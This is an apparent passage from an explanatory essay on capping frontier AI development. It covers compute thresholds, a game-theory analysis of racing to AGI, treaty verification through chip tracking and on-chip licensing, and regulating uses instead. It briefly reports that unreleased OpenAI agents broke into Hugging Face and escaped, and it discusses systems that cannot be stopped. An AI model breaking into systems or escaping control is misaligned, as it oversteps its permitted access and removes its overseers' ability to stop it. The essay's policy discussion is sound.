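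This covers the obvious workarounds, but the records would be hard to keep. The count stops wherever a person has made a significant change to the material, so a company could claim that its staff had edited a chatbot's answers before training on them. Web text poses a similar problem, because much of it may come from AI systems that nobody can identify.

Compute accounting also doesn't help when the parts are small, because a coordinator and a hundred narrow tools could together do a wide range of work while using far less than 10^27 FLOP. Aguirre recommends building systems from parts, as Drexler did, because people can see what passes between the parts. He expects the result to be general and capable but strictly controllable. Regulators would therefore have to assess the whole system, including how much it can do without approval, rather than rely on each part being narrow.

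### The case for racing, and the case against

A cap is of little use if a powerful state ignores it. Some people go further and argue that their own country should race to build AGI first. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out this view before criticising it. Supporters believe that AGI could be built soon, that whoever alone controls it will be able to dominate everyone else, and that a rival such as China is already racing or soon will be. They also argue that a slower pace would slow safety research, because researchers need advanced models to study. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project.

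Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a technical solution to misalignment would not prevent misuse, or a war started by a country that fears losing the race. Preventing those requires laws and agreements, which take time. Much safety research also tests whether a model is dangerous, and the results are of little use to a country that won't stop. They also doubt that the winner could dominate, because a small lead may not be enough and a rival could steal the leading model, train its own on that model's answers or sabotage the data centre.

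They express the argument as a game between two states, changing the payoffs as they go.

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | Racing alone | Holding back while the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After doubting that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma, like the earlier game between two firms. The last row favors restraint more, but still doesn't make it the better choice. If the rival holds back, a state gets 3 whether it races or not. If the rival races, the state gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. So racing never leaves a state worse off, and it has the higher expected payoff if there is any chance that the rival will race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that this chance isn't fixed, because a state that starts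 racing gives its rival a reason to do the same. They also caution against relying on the exact numbers.

Penalties would strengthen their case. Suppose sanctions reduce a state's payoff by 1 unit if it races alone, and let q be the probability that its rival holds back. Holding back then earns 3q on average, and racing earns 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Holding back is better if q is above one half. The state no longer needs to be certain that its rival will hold back, but it needs good evidence that the rival is more likely than not to do so.

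Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pact between the two countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years. Under another proposal, mutually assured AI malfunction, states would threaten to sabotage each other's most advanced projects. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might slow a race for a while, but worry that it could lead to missile strikes on data centres and then to a wider war.

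### Checking that nobody cheats

A treaty would need a way to detect secret training runs. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, and only a few companies can make them, so Scher and colleagues would monitor the chips:

1. Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies find the chips that already exist, using sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers.
2. Inspectors track new chips from the factory, so that nobody can smuggle them.
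3. Owners move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.
4. Inspectors in those facilities check whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones.

The limit of 16 chips fits the treaty's thresholds fairly well. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, 16 of them would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. But they could reach 10^22 FLOP in 18 days, so a small laboratory could break the monitoring rule without anyone noticing.

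Aguirre proposes building much of the checking into the chips. A chip could require a fresh licence after a set number of operations, or block connections to chips that aren't on an approved list. Its reply to a signed message could also show roughly where it is. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 2 milliseconds can't be more than 300 kilometres from the sender. Similar security features already protect phones, but a government that wanted to cheat would be a much more determined attacker.

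The fourth step may be the hardest, because in reinforcement learning a model attempts many tasks, and much of that computation could look like ordinary use of the model. Better methods for training across scattered sites would also make large data centres less necessary, giving inspectors more places to search.

Inspectors can't tell whether a model is narrow by counting operations. If a treaty allowed a large weather model but not a large language model, inspectors would have to examine the training data or test the model. One of Aguirre's chip functions could help by producing cryptographic proof of the code, data and computation that went into a model. But states would have to accept much closer inspection than a simple cap requires.

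### Regulating uses instead

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think that limiting what developers may build is the wrong approach. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society over decades. They distinguish a system's capability from its power, which depends on what people let it do. Organisations can limit that power with access controls, monitoring and human oversight. Against misuse, they favour defences where the harm would occur. A model can't detect whether the email it is writing is for marketing or fraud, but a mail provider can still block a fraudulent one. They also argue that attempts to stop AI from spreading are hard to enforce and concentrate power in a few companies.

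DNA screening is a good example in their favour. Their approach also keeps the benefits of general systems and doesn't require rival states to trust each other.

The July break-in at Hugging Face is harder to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's view. OpenAI was still testing the agents involved and had not released them, so rules about deployment would have come too late. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that this was an ordinary security failure, which better monitoring could catch. That reply is reasonable for agents that can be stopped after they escape, but Aguirre and MIRI are worried about systems that can't be stopped. Controlling how AI is used protects against those systems only if the controls never fail.

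### Where the proposals stood in late 2026

As of December 2026, no government is known to have adopted any of these caps. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. But Scher and colleagues acknowledged the same year that the political will for their treaty did not exist, and proposed reaching the treaty in stages.

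Aguirre thought the will to impose such limits would probably come from either campaigning or a serious accident caused by AI. The break-ins of 2026 were serious enough for OpenAI to interrupt training, and in November Amodei called for laws to control the pace of development. A slower pace would give safety researchers more time, but it would still let developers build systems that are general, autonomous and highly capable.

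Only the EU's thresholds in the table above have legal force. A developer that passes the one at 10^25 FLOP takes on extra duties but can still train a larger model.
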